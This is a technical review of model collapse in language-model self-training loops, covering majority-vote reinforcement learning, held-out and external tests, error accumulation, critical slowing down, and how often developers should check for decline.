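To test the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the reward kept rising while reward accuracy and true performance fell. They repeated the 32-, 128- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds. None of the three 32-problem runs collapsed, and all three 512-problem runs did. With only three seeds, the true collapse rate at 512 problems could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence.

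Repetition does not explain the difference. At 32 problems per step, the model trained on each problem 600 times with the smallest set, about 38 times with the 512-problem set, and just over once with the largest.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems causes only local changes, while a larger set shifts the model's overall behaviour. As evidence, they measured cumulative drift from the starting model on the training problems. The KL divergence was 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference is small for two runs that ended so differently, which would make an alarm threshold hard to set. The 512-problem run had also already collapsed, so its higher figure may partly reflect the collapse itself.

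*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, offers a more specific explanation. Problems share the model's parameters, so an update on one can move the answers to all of them in the same direction, for example toward a number the model tends to output. Every problem contributes to this shared direction, while updates specific to one problem occur only when that problem comes up.

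Ding's model uses problems with two possible answers, plus and minus. If the model answers plus with probability p, its logit is z = ln[p/(1 − p)], which is zero at 50% and positive when plus is more likely. With three responses per problem, a majority-vote update moves the logit on average in proportion to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This push is zero at 50%, grows to a maximum of 0.096 at about 79% (z = 1.317), then shrinks as the model approaches certainty.

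Suppose half the problems favour plus and half favour minus, each with 62% confidence, so their pushes cancel in the shared direction. If chance adds 0.1 to every logit, the problems favouring plus become more confident and their push grows to 0.067, while the push toward minus falls to 0.047. This imbalance increases the tilt toward plus. Above 79% confidence, the more confident side has the weaker push, so the tilt shrinks.

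Collapse then depends on whether the problems become confident before the tilt grows large enough to reverse the minority's answers. Adding problems slows the first process, because each one comes up less often, but does not slow the second. The critical number of problems is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial tilt caused by sampling noise, and λ is how strongly the shared direction moves each problem's logit. The initial confidence a is each logit's starting distance from zero, F(a) is the push at that confidence, and F* is the maximum push, 0.096. The formula applies only if a is below 1.317. Above that, the theory predicts no collapse, regardless of the number of problems.

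At 62% confidence, a = 0.5 and F(a) = 0.058, so the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514. Ding's simulations suggest that the numerator is about 2.64. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives a critical size of about 514 problems, close to the 536 estimated directly from the simulated runs. Doubling λ to 0.2 reduces it to about 128. Both sizes are similar to the dataset sizes in He and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't support the theory, because Ding chose λ rather than measuring it in a language model.

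In the simulations, the majority was initially right on 80% of problems. Above the critical size, accuracy fell to 50% and the reward reached 99.9%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. Near the critical size, some runs collapsed and others did not, even with identical settings. Chance determined the outcome within about the first 100 of 300 passes, while the model was still uncertain about many problems, so no measurement taken before training could have predicted it with certainty.

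The theory suggests a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers: the same answer becomes more common across unrelated problems. This sign hasn't been tested as an alarm in language models, and Ding's own network experiments show how it could fail.

### Predicting collapse before training

Ding tested the theory on a small two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its task was to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Brief training with correct answers brought it to between 82% and 92% accuracy before majority-vote training began. Ding counted a run as collapsed if at least three-quarters of the training problems ended with the same answer, and 71% of the 924 runs collapsed.

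One version of the network had a built-in symmetry that cancelled the shared direction, and none of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared direction back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a network of this size.

Ding then tried to predict the outcomes from measurements taken before majority-vote training. These included the network's initial confidence on each problem and how an update on one problem changed its answers to others. Ding used these measurements in simulations to estimate each run's probability of collapse.

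The estimates ranked the runs well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. Most of this success came from recognising the networks with no shared direction.

The predicted probabilities of collapse were too low, averaging 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. For each of 154 combinations of network, settings and dataset size, Ding also predicted whether most of the six runs would collapse. These predictions were right for 71% of the combinations, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. Of the 44 errors, 43 were missed collapses.

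One network was so confident at the start that the theory predicted almost no growth in a shared tilt, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Some initial measurements also quickly became outdated. In another network, updates on one problem at first strengthened the model's existing answers to others, which protects against collapse, but the measure of this effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass over the data.

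Ding also tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for answering plus and minus equally often across problems. In the 24 runs with a sufficiently large bonus, the network never ended up giving nearly all problems the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned an arbitrary rule that split the problems evenly and was unrelated to the digit sums. An alarm that checks whether every problem gets the same answer would have missed this failure.

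The theory has not been tested on a pretrained language model, but He and colleagues used such models to develop a different forecast, the Model Collapse Step. They run majority-vote training on a copy of the model and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. In seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, this took 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

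The measure is meant to help developers choose a model for that kind of training. It does not predict when a given majority-vote run will fail, because the step at which a model collapses also depends on the settings. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed within 20 steps under its least stable settings and after about 1,000 under its most stable. The ranking of the seven models stayed fairly similar when He and colleagues changed the settings, so it is still reliable enough for choosing between them.

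An alarm set at the 1% threshold would also come too late. Every problem with a correct majority has a reward accuracy of 100%, so average reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if the majority is wrong on more than 99% of problems. In the three-answer example, the problem with the wrong majority crosses the threshold at the sixth update, when accuracy has fallen from 35% to 1.3%.

He and colleagues describe the Model Collapse Step as requiring no correct answers, but their definition of reward accuracy contradicts this because it compares the reward from each vote with the reward based on the correct answer. Although the training uses no labels, a developer needs known answers to tell when to stop. A small audited sample might be enough, though detecting a fall in reward accuracy below 1% would take several hundred responses.

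They estimate that measuring the collapse step for all seven models takes 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion for full training with correct answers. The estimate assumes batches of 32 problems. With their default batch size of 64 and the same number of steps, it would take only 2.8 times fewer tokens.

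## Performance on tests from outside the loop

When a model's own votes determine its reward, only a comparison with correct answers can reliably reveal a failure. A held-out test provides correct answers for items the model has not trained on, but the test can still depend on the self-training loop.

Many held-out tests use new items from the training distribution. Others use harder items, such as longer sums, or different kinds of items, such as algebra after training on word problems. In an external test, both the items and the scoring come from outside the loop, and the items differ from the training tasks.

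Suppose a model in a loop writes its own mathematics questions. At first, 70% of the questions need one step and the rest need several, and the model solves 90% of one-step questions and 50% of multi-step ones. Some generations later, 95% of its questions need one step, and it solves 95% of one-step questions but only 30% of multi-step ones. The external test contains equal numbers of each kind. In the last row, the loop's own judge marks that test. The judge accepts every right answer, and the share of wrong answers it accepts has risen from 50% to 80%.

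| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the current model | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| New questions in the original proportions | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| Multi-step questions only | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| External test | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| External items, marked by the loop's judge | 85.0% | 92.5% |

The score in the first row rises partly because the model now writes mostly questions it can solve. External test items do not help if the loop's judge grades the answers.

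In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained 14-million-parameter models to add, partly on the models' own answers. On sums written in the usual order, accuracy dropped to 80% when a digit had to be carried across 20 columns in a row. Ordinary test items would miss this weakness because random sums almost never need such a long carry, so Lee and colleagues constructed a test for it.

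### What makes a test external

Test items must stay private, because published questions and answers can end up in training data. In the preprint *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) consider the public benchmark MATH-500 thoroughly contaminated for their model, Qwen3-8B. They also used the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition held after the model's training data ended in March 2025.

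People or a program must score the external tests, because a model acting as judge could miss the improvements and errors the tests are meant to detect. In the repair experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, when Gemini 3 Flash had needed user feedback to fix the planted error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the successful repair in only 54.6% of pairs.

Mechanical scoring can also mislead. When Xu and colleagues trained one model on answers from a more verbose teacher, the share of its test answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. This made the most effective training method look like the most destructive. Recording how many answers are incomplete helps avoid such false alarms.

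The test also needs new items from time to time. Yang and colleagues argue that static benchmarks quickly become outdated and propose automated evaluation that guides the loop as it runs. That may help training, but the evaluation is then no longer external to the loop. A developer can instead replace old items with new private ones, and run both versions on the same model to measure how much of any change in score comes from the new items being easier or harder.

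### How selection brings a test into the loop

A test can influence a model even if none of the test's items appear in the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 variants in each generation and keeps the one with the highest score on a fixed set of 500 items. The variants are equally good in general, but chance differences make their scores on these items vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best variant scores about 1.9 points above the mean. If each generation inherits the previous winner's advantage and varies just as much, ten generations of selection raise the score by about 19 points, while scores on a fresh test do not improve.

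In one experiment, Lee and colleagues openly used test results inside the training loop. To speed up training, they drew each round's new problems from every difficulty level on which the model scored above 99% in evaluation. The model then progressed from five-digit to ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. They acknowledge that a practical loop would not have this information and would need a substitute.

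Using an external test only to decide whether to stop the loop reveals much less about the test's items than using it to choose between variants. Choosing one of 20 variants can pass on up to ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats per generation, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for a decision to stop or continue. But if the developer keeps restarting the loop with new settings until the test no longer triggers a stop, they are again using the test for selection.

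### How many items a test needs

Small declines are hard to detect. Suppose accuracy falls from p₁ to p₂ and the developer tests each generation on a separate random sample of items. The number of items needed per generation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 50% to 48%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4996/0.0004, or about 9,800 items. A fall to 45% needs about 1,560 items and a fall to 40% about 385. With 500 items per generation, the smallest fall that a developer can reliably detect is about 9 percentage points.

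Reusing the same items reduces these numbers, because items that are right both times or wrong both times cancel out. If d is the share of items whose result changes in either direction and δ is the net fall, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (d − δ²) / δ²

If 4% of items change from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, then d, the share of items that change, is 10%, and detecting the two-point fall in accuracy takes about 1,950 items.

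Some results change even when the model does not. Xu and colleagues ran an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 problems, always choosing the most likely next token, and 7.5% of the results changed, mostly because of how the server batched requests. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, 18.9% changed. If 20% of results differed between two tests, detecting the two-point fall would take about 3,900 items.

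Asking each question several times reduces this noise. When Xu and colleagues estimated each problem's success rate from 128 answers, only 0.8% of the 1,163 problems changed between solved and unsolved. However, repeated answers cannot replace additional problems. Collecting 128 answers to each of 60 AIME problems determines the average score on those problems to within about one percentage point, but as an estimate of accuracy on similar problems, the score still has a standard error of up to 5 points.

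Reusing a fixed test set means that the same gaps and leaks affect the results for every generation. If the set omits a skill that the model is losing, no later test on it will reveal the loss. Every reuse also gives the developer another chance to select for those particular items. A compromise is to test every generation on about 2,000 fixed items and occasionally check the result on a fresh private sample.

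Adding test items does not reduce the variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues ran the same majority-vote method with three different random seeds, and accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

### How errors accumulate in arithmetic

Lee and colleagues show how small errors can grow until a loop fails. They trained each addition model on two million correct sums with up to 10 or 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, and the researchers continued training it on those answers and all the earlier data.

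When numbers were written with the last digit first, so that carries followed the order of writing, a model that started with 16 digits reached about 100 with near-perfect accuracy and no filtering. With digits in the usual order, performance began to deteriorate after a few of the ten rounds. Discarding unusually short answers, which often had missing digits, prevented this. After 60 rounds with this filter, accuracy was still above 98% for sums with up to 70 digits.

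Lee and colleagues describe an "error avalanche", in which wrong answers at one length reduce accuracy at the next. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and grows by half each round, it reaches 0.8% after five rounds, 5.8% after ten and 44% after fifteen. Detecting the rise after five rounds would take roughly 1,500 independent test items per round, even though errors are already compounding by then. If the error rate instead fell by 10% each round, the errors would die out.

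One experiment tested how much error a loop can tolerate by adding artificial mistakes to the training data at round 5 or round 20 of the last-digit-first task, then continuing for five more rounds. The model tolerated errors up to a threshold, beyond which accuracy crashed, and this threshold was higher at round 20 than at round 5. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more damage than random numbers of the right length.

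In a related test after eight rounds, the model remained accurate when up to 80% of the new 19-digit sums had random answers. The 80% covers only those new sums, and the earlier data stayed in the mixture. At a similar error rate, the model's own errors did more harm than random ones, because consistent mistakes teach a wrong rule while random mistakes largely cancel out. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of its own errors a loop can tolerate.

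### Self-improvement reversal

A model can also lose abilities while its benchmark score is still rising. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, called this "self-improvement reversal". They repeatedly trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on its own solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems. They checked these solutions against the known answers, so the reversal did not depend on a flawed judge.

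One study compared three methods: imitating correct solutions, training on preferences between correct and incorrect solutions, and alternating between the two. GSM8K accuracy rose from 61.8% after initial training to 68.9%, 71.0% and 72.8%, respectively, at each method's best iteration. But the solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and equations, and accuracy on harder algebra problems from another collection fell with imitation and the alternating method.

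Preference training improved overall accuracy on the algebra problems but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a gain on simple problems that harmed performance on complex ones. However, they divided the gap by accuracy on the easiest level, and that ratio can grow even if both levels improve. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on easy problems and from 10% to 11% on hard ones, the relative gap grows from 75% to 78%.

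Later work found similar patterns. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models solved more problems within a few attempts while their outputs became less diverse. In *Better, Faster* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on medical exam questions rose and then fell within five rounds of self-training with each of two standard methods.

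Xu and colleagues found that a model's average accuracy can rise even as it loses the ability to solve some problems. After three rounds of STaR, which keeps solutions that reach the known answer, Qwen3-8B's mean accuracy on 1,163 problems had risen by 5.6 points. But it could no longer solve 106 problems that it could solve before, compared with a median of 8 apparent losses for an untrained copy under the same procedure. The problems were chosen to be near the limit of the model's ability, so the loss rate would probably be lower on a typical test. Counting individual gains and losses also has only about a tenth of the statistical power of comparing averages.

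### Does external performance fall first?

External accuracy can fall while the headline score rises. In the sharpening example from the first section, training moves probability from two equally likely alternatives to the model's favourite answer. Suppose the favourite is right on 60% of training-like questions, as before, but on only 25% of external ones, and one of the alternatives is right whenever the favourite is wrong.

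| Share of the favourite answer | Answer entropy, in nats | Training-like accuracy | External accuracy | Independent items needed to detect the external fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.09 | 36% | 32.5% | – |
| 50% | 1.04 | 40% | 31.3% | 21,800 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 48% | 28.8% | 2,400 |
| 100% | 0 | 60% | 25.0% | 570 |

External accuracy and entropy both begin to fall with the first update, but a test of ordinary size detects the fall in accuracy much later. An external test can therefore warn of collapse earlier than the headline benchmark but still later than the internal change that causes the damage.

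The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, a September 2026 preprint by Wang, Li and colleagues. They ran R-Zero, a loop in which one model writes questions and another answers them, for 15 rounds with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They tested it on 500 held-out competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight solutions per problem.

| Round | Pass@1 | Solved within eight attempts | Entropy of solution paths | Distinct correct paths per problem |
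|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 1.89 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.17 | 1.41 |

Diversity peaked at round 3, one round before accuracy, but this order is uncertain because the differences between these rounds are small. In a single run, the sampling error in the round-to-round change in pass@1 could be as high as 1.1 points.

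Wang and colleagues proposed a warning signal that they call learnable information gain. They fit a small language model to one round's data, then subtract its average loss on that data from its average loss on the next round's data. With a perfect fit, the gain equals

D(p_t‖p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1})

where p_t is the distribution of round t's data. The gain reached zero at round 3, while reward variance, predictive entropy and two measures of wording diversity gave no clear warning. Wang and colleagues date the decline in accuracy to round 9 and claim a lead of six rounds. But accuracy had already fallen by nearly five points at round 8, so the lead was at most five rounds.

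Zero gain means that new data are no harder to predict than old data, which does not always indicate damage. In a loop that only resamples its own output, the expected gain is zero from the first generation, because the loss of entropy cancels the divergence. It is also zero in a healthy loop that has stabilized. Stopping the healthy loop because of a false alarm would do little harm, since it has nothing more to learn.

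Across six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. All six runs eventually declined, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. One of the methods was R-Diverse, which is designed to preserve variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports steady improvement over the five iterations of its original experiment, while R-Zero's average on mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 42.9 between the third and fifth. A run that is still improving after five rounds may therefore decline later.

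In Wu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the harder algebra problems fell while the GSM8K score was still rising, but diversity was declining too. The evidence supports using shifted tests to detect damage that the headline benchmark misses. It does not establish that external performance declines before the other warning signs, partly because the MATH problems are close to the training tasks.

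### External performance as the reference

The strongest reason to use external tests is that a fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than a change in entropy or drift, which can also occur during healthy learning. Like Zhou's hidden answer key, an external test checks answers against something the loop does not control.

Even label accuracy, the most direct signal in majority-vote training, can rise while the model is failing on an external test. In one of Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the accuracy of the majority vote on training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%. Over the same period, the share of the model's AIME answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly.

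External performance can also provide a common definition of failure. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) defines collapse as a decline in held-out performance. If researchers chose in advance an external test and the size of the drop that counts as failure, they could measure every signal's lead time against the same event. An alarm would count as false if the run's external score held steady.

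A test from outside the loop must also be sensitive enough to show real change. Xu and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-8B on solutions from a stronger model. Its AIME accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points, whereas the change from self-training on majority-vote answers ranged from −1.5 to +3.3 points. The small effect of self-training was therefore not due to an insensitive test.

Tests that measure only accuracy can miss collapse, because collapse also includes loss of diversity. Having the model attempt each external question many times would show whether it can still find less likely correct answers. For stories and other open-ended writing, human readers would need to judge the variety across sets of responses as well as the quality of each one.

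## Whether collapse gives enough warning to act

How much warning a developer gets depends on how quickly the damage develops and how often they check for it. Even an accurate measurement is useless if a self-training loop can go from healthy to collapsed between checks. Ecologists and climate scientists face the same problem with fish stocks and ocean currents, and much of the theory comes from them.

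### Critical slowing down

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system into a very different state. As fishing increases, for example, a fish population may shrink only slightly and then crash. The size of the population gives little warning of the crash, but how quickly it recovers from disturbances can. Close to the threshold, the forces that restore the population weaken, so it takes longer to return to normal after a bad year. Proverbio and colleagues looked for this effect, called critical slowing down, in beehives.

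Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain how it shows up in data. Let y_t be the system's deviation from its normal state at step t, a the share of a deviation that remains one step later, and ε_t a random disturbance with variance 1. Then

y_{t+1} = a y_t + σ ε_t

The autocorrelation between successive values is a, and the variance is σ²/(1 − a²). A deviation takes −1/ln a steps to shrink to 37% of its size, a common definition of recovery time.

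| Share remaining after one step (a) | Recovery time, in steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.3σ² |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 5.3σ² |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 50σ² |

In a simulated fish population, heavier fishing raised autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90 and standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091. Scheffer and colleagues also cite an analysis in which autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the Earth's past.

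They list several reasons why the signs may not appear. A sudden shock can push a system into another state while it is still far from the threshold, and conditions can change too fast for the signs to show up in the fluctuations. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation may also require a long series. Ten generations of self-training provide only ten data points, and if the true autocorrelation is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.27, which is too imprecise to distinguish 0.5 from 0.9 reliably. Reinforcement learning provides more data, with hundreds of steps per run. But long series did not help with the beehives, where the same signs often rose in healthy colonies.

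A more direct method is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. A developer could do this on a copy of the training loop by adding examples of one kind of answer to one generation's data. If each generation keeps 90% of the previous generation's excess, the excess halves in about seven generations, but if each keeps 99%, halving takes about 69. The test therefore takes longer as the loop gets closer to the threshold.

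### The argument that entropy gives no warning

Truong and Truong argue in *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a preprint revised in March 2026, that critical slowing down does not occur in most self-training loops.

1. Self-training follows a simple rule. Suppose a model gives outcome s the probability P_t(s), a developer samples from it at temperature T, and the next model trains on the result plus a share β of outside data. If there are N possible outcomes and the outside data cover them evenly, then P_{t+1}(s) = (1 − β) P_t(s)^{1/T} / Σ P_t(s′)^{1/T} + β/N.
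2. This rule has a threshold. A small deviation from an even distribution changes by a factor of (1 − β)/T each generation, so it fades if T is above 1 − β and grows if T is below it. With 10% outside data, the threshold is a temperature of 0.9.
3. Collapse at the threshold is abrupt. With 50 outcomes and 0.3% outside data, the rule has a second stable state in which one outcome has a probability of 82%. Its entropy is 1.18 nats, compared with 3.91 for the even distribution, and there is no stable state in between for the system to settle in.
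4. Critical slowing down precedes only continuous transitions, in which the new state emerges gradually from the old one. The variance and autocorrelation of entropy therefore remain finite up to the threshold and give no warning.
5. The collapsed state is stable, so late remedies such as adding more varied data fail. The developer has to keep the temperature above 1 − β from the start.

Truong and Truong predict collapse when α = 1/T reaches 1/(1 − β). They tested this on a two-layer Transformer with a 50-token vocabulary, using 92 combinations of settings and eight random seeds for each. The networks collapsed abruptly, with an entropy gap of 2.92 nats, but only when α was about 15% above the predicted threshold.

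They attribute this difference to the small vocabulary. But the formula for the threshold does not depend on N, and a direct simulation of the rule with the same 50 outcomes matched the formula to within 0.2%. The difference probably comes from something in neural network training that the rule leaves out.

### Problems with the argument

The theory's equations imply critical slowing down. The factor (1 − β)/T is the share of a deviation that remains after one generation (a in the earlier table). With 10% outside data, this share is 0.9 at a temperature of 1, where recovery takes 9.5 generations, and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.909, where it takes 99.5. Recovery time is finite at every temperature above the threshold, as Truong and Truong claim, but it grows without limit as the temperature falls toward the threshold. They find the same slowing on the collapse side of the threshold, where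 the time to collapse grows in proportion to 1/(α − α_c), with α_c the threshold value of α.

The claim that slowing down requires a continuous transition also conflicts with the standard theory. Scheffer and colleagues use the fold, an abrupt transition with a jump to a distant state, as their main example, and they cite a proof that slowing down occurs in every continuous model that approaches a fold. They also show that the recovery rate falls to zero at a transcritical bifurcation, where two equilibria meet and exchange stability. Truong and Truong use this same type of transition to derive their collapse times.

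Another problem is that the collapsed state can be stable even when α is slightly below the threshold, α_c. This contradicts Truong and Truong's claim that every starting distribution returns to the even one when α is below α_c. But it follows from their own proof of an abrupt jump, which shows that the collapsed state is stable at the threshold and changes smoothly on either side of it. The same happened in their networks, where both states were stable when α was between 97% and 100% of its threshold value.

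For 50 outcomes and 10% outside data, the rule gives a stable even distribution at temperatures above 0.9, but the collapsed state also persists up to about 0.955. Between those temperatures, a disturbance can cause collapse. At 0.92, raising one outcome's probability from 2% to 3.3% is enough if the others stay equal to one another. Slowing down might show that the loop had become fragile, but not when such a disturbance would come.

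By the same calculation, a developer can still reverse collapse in this model at a late stage by raising the temperature far enough. At a temperature of 1, no collapsed state exists, and any distribution moves 10% of the way back to the even one each generation.

The rule also leaves out sampling noise. At a temperature of 1 with no outside data, it predicts no change. But if each generation trains on only 100 samples, the chance that two random outputs differ falls by 1% of its current value each generation, from 98% to about 36% after 100 generations. Adding 10% outside data would keep that chance at about 94%. Noise also matters for the claim about warnings, because a model without random disturbances has no fluctuations whose variance could rise.

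Real outside data are not spread evenly over all possible outcomes, so the threshold for a language model may not be 1 − β. Truong and Truong still present Shumailov and colleagues' experiment as support for the rule. They assume it used temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9, and they count label smoothing, which gives every token a little probability during training, as outside data. But the experiment generated text with beam search, which the rule does not cover.

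### Visible decline after the threshold

Even if nothing gave warning before the threshold, a developer could still see the decline after it. The developer usually chooses the temperature and the share of outside data. A loop with these settings fixed starts on one side of the threshold rather than drifting toward it. Whether there is time to act therefore depends on how long a loop on the wrong side takes to collapse.

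The table applies the rule to 50 outcomes with 10% outside data and a temperature of 0.8, which is below the threshold of 0.9. One outcome starts at 3%, and the others share the rest equally.

| Generation | Probability of the leading outcome | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.91 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 3.90 |
| 8 | 7.5% | 3.87 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 3.78 |
| 12 | 24.4% | 3.50 |
| 14 | 50.3% | 2.63 |
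| 16 | 77.3% | 1.42 |
| 20 | 87.1% | 0.89 |

An alarm set at a 10% fall in entropy goes off in generation 12, four generations before entropy drops below half its starting value. The leading outcome's probability gives earlier warning, since it has more than doubled by generation 8, when entropy has fallen only 1%.

Collapse may be slower in practice than predicted. Truong and Truong's networks took 2.7 times as long to collapse as their formula predicted when α was 30% above the threshold, and 4 times as long when it was 40% above. But some signs change only once the damage has begun. In Mullett's reanalysis of Shumailov and colleagues' results, the persistence sign jumped when collapse began.

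### A fall within a single training run

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a June preprint from Meta, reports much less time to react. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. Unit tests checked each answer, and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, made the passing answers more likely.

In one diagnostic run, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The main experiments used ten consecutive "campaigns" of 20 steps each. Lin defines the onset of collapse as the first step after the peak at which pass@1 is below 30% of its peak. The average onset was step 16.7, with no steps remaining in the campaign. On average, 78% of the drop from the peak to the final value happened in a single step. Lin concludes that a check at the end of a campaign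 comes too late to prevent the fall.

The measurements are too noisy to confirm that pass@1 dropped so suddenly. Each step's value comes from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem, so an easy problem followed by a hard one can look like a collapse. Lin smooths the values over five steps to study trends but uses individual values to compare the start and end of training.

Comparing the highest reading with the last one also exaggerates the decline. Across 47 campaigns with the 7-billion-parameter model, the average gap was 17.6 percentage points. A model that never changed would show the same average gap over 20 steps if its readings varied independently with a standard deviation of about 9 points, because the highest of 20 such readings is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

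The reported onset may not mark a collapse. Lin gives an onset for 47 of 50 campaigns, but by a separate count only about a quarter of campaigns ended below 30% of their peak. Campaigns ran for an average of 16.5 steps, so an onset at step 16.7 may be the last recorded step. This would also explain why no steps remained, although the planned length was 20.

A test of saved models from the diagnostic run raises similar doubts. Lin trained the models saved at steps 50, 100 and 150 for 20 more steps. Their final pass@1 was 81%, 77% and 0%, which Lin interprets as evidence that a collapsed model cannot recover. But their average pass@1 over those 20 steps was 27%, 31% and 24%, and the supposedly collapsed step-150 model started at 41%. Individual readings clearly depend heavily on which problem came up.

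### Early stopping and KL penalties

Lin then tested whether stopping earlier would preserve more of the gains. Under the early-stopping rule, each campaign after the first started from the best saved model of the previous one. Each of these campaigns ran for three more steps than the previous one had taken to reach its peak, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. Lin also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model after ten campaigns.

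| Training method | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2% to 18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1% to 28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7% to 25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0% to 28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping nearly doubled REINFORCE's final score and used about 55% as much computing time, but the intervals overlap. The untrained model scored 25.0% in a single evaluation, so early stopping seems to have limited the damage without producing a lasting improvement.

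One of the three runs that combined GRPO with early stopping scored 33% to 34% at the end of the eighth and ninth campaigns, then fell to zero in the tenth. The early-stopping rule sets each campaign's length in advance, so it could not respond to the fall.

Lin also simulated a rule that responds during the campaign by stopping after three consecutive declines of more than two percentage points each. On the records of the five REINFORCE runs, the rule reached 34.2% (interval 32.5% to 36.3%). This figure is probably too optimistic, because it uses the highest reading before the rule stopped, which may reflect an easy problem, and because Lin did not train any models with the rule.

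A check at the end of a campaign can still help if the developer has saved earlier versions of the model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, REINFORCE alone ended at 4.9% and early stopping at 8.2%. A system that reviewed each campaign only after it finished, and could return to the best saved model, reached 9.5%. It beat REINFORCE alone in four of five paired runs, and its average advantage was 4.6 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 8.9.

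KL penalties did not prevent the decline. In a separate test with the 7-billion-parameter model, Lin ran three consecutive 50-step campaigns under each of three penalty settings, and pass@1 peaked at 94% or higher in every campaign. Without a penalty, pass@1 ended the three campaigns at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a fixed penalty, it ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and with a penalty that increased from one campaign to the next, it ended at 0%, 6% and 0%.

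Lin suggests that the penalty kept the model close to the damaged version left by the previous campaign, but that can't explain the low scores in the first campaign, which started from an undamaged model. Lin does not report how many runs these figures come from, and they are again individual readings. He and colleagues also found that a KL penalty only briefly delayed collapse, but the one Ackermann and colleagues used with a flawed judge prevented a severe loss of accuracy.

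### How often to check

The interval between checks determines how much of a signal's lead time a developer can use. Suppose the signal becomes detectable L steps before failure, the developer checks every k steps, and responding takes r steps. The signal can appear at any point between two checks, so up to k steps may pass before the developer sees it. The time to spare is therefore at least

L − k − r

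and L − k/2 − r on average. If the interval is longer than L − r, the developer will catch only a fraction (L − r)/k of failures in time. The table assumes a lead time of ten steps and a response that takes two.

| Steps between checks | Failures caught in time | Steps to spare in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | None |
| 10 | 80% | None |
| 5 | 100% | 3 |
| 1 | 100% | 7 |

Waiting for several consecutive alarms uses up more of the lead time. If the developer waits for three, the last comes two intervals after the first. With checks every five steps, this adds a delay of ten steps, and every response comes too late. With a check at every step, the added delay is two steps, which still leaves at least five to spare. Frequent checks usually need a requirement like this, or a stricter threshold, to limit false alarms.

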